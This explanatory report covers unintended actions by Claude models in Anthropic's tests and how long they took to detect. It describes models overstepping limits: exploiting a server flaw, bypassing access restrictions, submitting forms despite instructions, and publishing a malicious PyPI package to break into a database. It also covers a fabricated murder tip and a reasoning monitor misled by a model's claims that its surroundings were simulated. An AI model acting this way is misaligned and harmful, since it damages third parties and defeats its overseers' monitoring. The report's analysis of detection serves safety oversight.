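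### A false tip about a murder

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic described a different group of failures in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. They happened during the company's own tests and its staff's work, not in customers' use, but they involved real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic groups them into four kinds: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool.

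Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a test in which a university's online analysis tool returned an error, and Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the university's server and used it to finish the calculation. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Anthropic classes most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around the obstacle instead of stopping.

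The model faced no obstacle in the best-known case. On 18 July an automated process had Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched "the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect.

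The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company's account of the model's instructions. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A monitor that compared the model's actions with those instructions might well have found nothing wrong.

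The police didn't notice either. Their website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. That prevented any harm to the investigation, but it also meant no detective read the tip and wondered who had sent it. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it.

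*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, during an internal review, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay lasted 81 days, 72 of them before Anthropic discovered the tip, so telling the police on the day of the discovery would have shortened it by only nine days.

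The company judges that the cases found so far "had minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier in the year. It thinks Haiku 4.5 was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis might change its view. The police replied that their own safeguards had limited the effect, and that this did not make a fabricated witness any less serious.

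Both are right about the facts. Nobody acted on the tip because a spam filter caught it. Anthropic didn't control the filter, and police officials have not explained why it caught the tip. If the same words had appeared on another site, a detective could have gone looking for a witness who didn't exist.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Ghaffary also reports that US officials announced that AI companies must notify the parties affected by such incidents.

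### The search for earlier break-ins

The earlier break-ins took even longer to find. They happened during tests of hacking ability, in which a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Anthropic's models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly left the connection open while setting up the tests. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the site most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

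On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident, which prompted Anthropic to start checking its own records two days later. Anthropic found three incidents that none of its monitors had flagged, the earliest from April.

That first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which staff thought a model could have reached the internet, but it missed others where this was also possible. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

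Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first check flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9 per cent, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed all of those, which would have taken a person about 77 working years at a minute each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four incidents again is a good sign, but four is a small sample. A search that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. The researchers also knew what these four looked like when they designed the search, so it may be worse at finding other kinds.

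The delay was long partly because Anthropic generally ran automatic reviews of its tests only afterwards, and only on a sample of transcripts. The four incidents involved seven runs. A company that reviews a random 1 per cent of its transcripts would have a 93 per cent chance of missing all seven. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so checking every transcript during the run would have left plenty of time to intervene.

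Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Its new blocking monitors reliably caught all three. New monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards caught two but missed the one involving PyPI, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. However, Anthropic built the new monitors after learning of the incidents, and the test didn't measure how many false alarms they would raise in ordinary use.

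### Which routes are quickest?

The table compares how long it took for several failures from 2025 and 2026 to come to light.

| Failure | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude agents refused parts of a task | Manual review | 3 days |
| Waymo cars passed stopped school buses | Automatic monitoring, then engineers who noticed a pattern | 1 to 6 weeks after the first recorded case |
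| Claude sent requests to the wrong servers | Users' complaints | About 3 weeks until an investigation began |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Internal review | 72 days |
| Earliest of the first three break-ins | Search of records after OpenAI's disclosure | 3 to 4 months |
| Fourth break-in | Staff gathering records for METR | About 7 months |

The first row comes from a brief report on Webull, and the cases are too few and too different to give a typical delay for each route. But they suggest why the delays vary so much. Users complain quickly when a failure disrupts their own work, although a company may take weeks to distinguish reports of a real fault from routine complaints. Nobody was using Haiku 4.5 when it sent the false tip, so no user could complain.

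Outside parties can report a failure only if they notice it, and the Philadelphia police did not notice. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5, the testers themselves discovered that the model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet, and they reported the actions on 4 August.

Searching old records can reveal failures that everyone missed at the time, if someone kept the records and knows what to look for.

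The delays in the table are probably shorter than for failures in general, because a list like this can include only failures that people have already found. If a failure from October 2026 takes seven months to find, it won't appear in such a list until May 2027.
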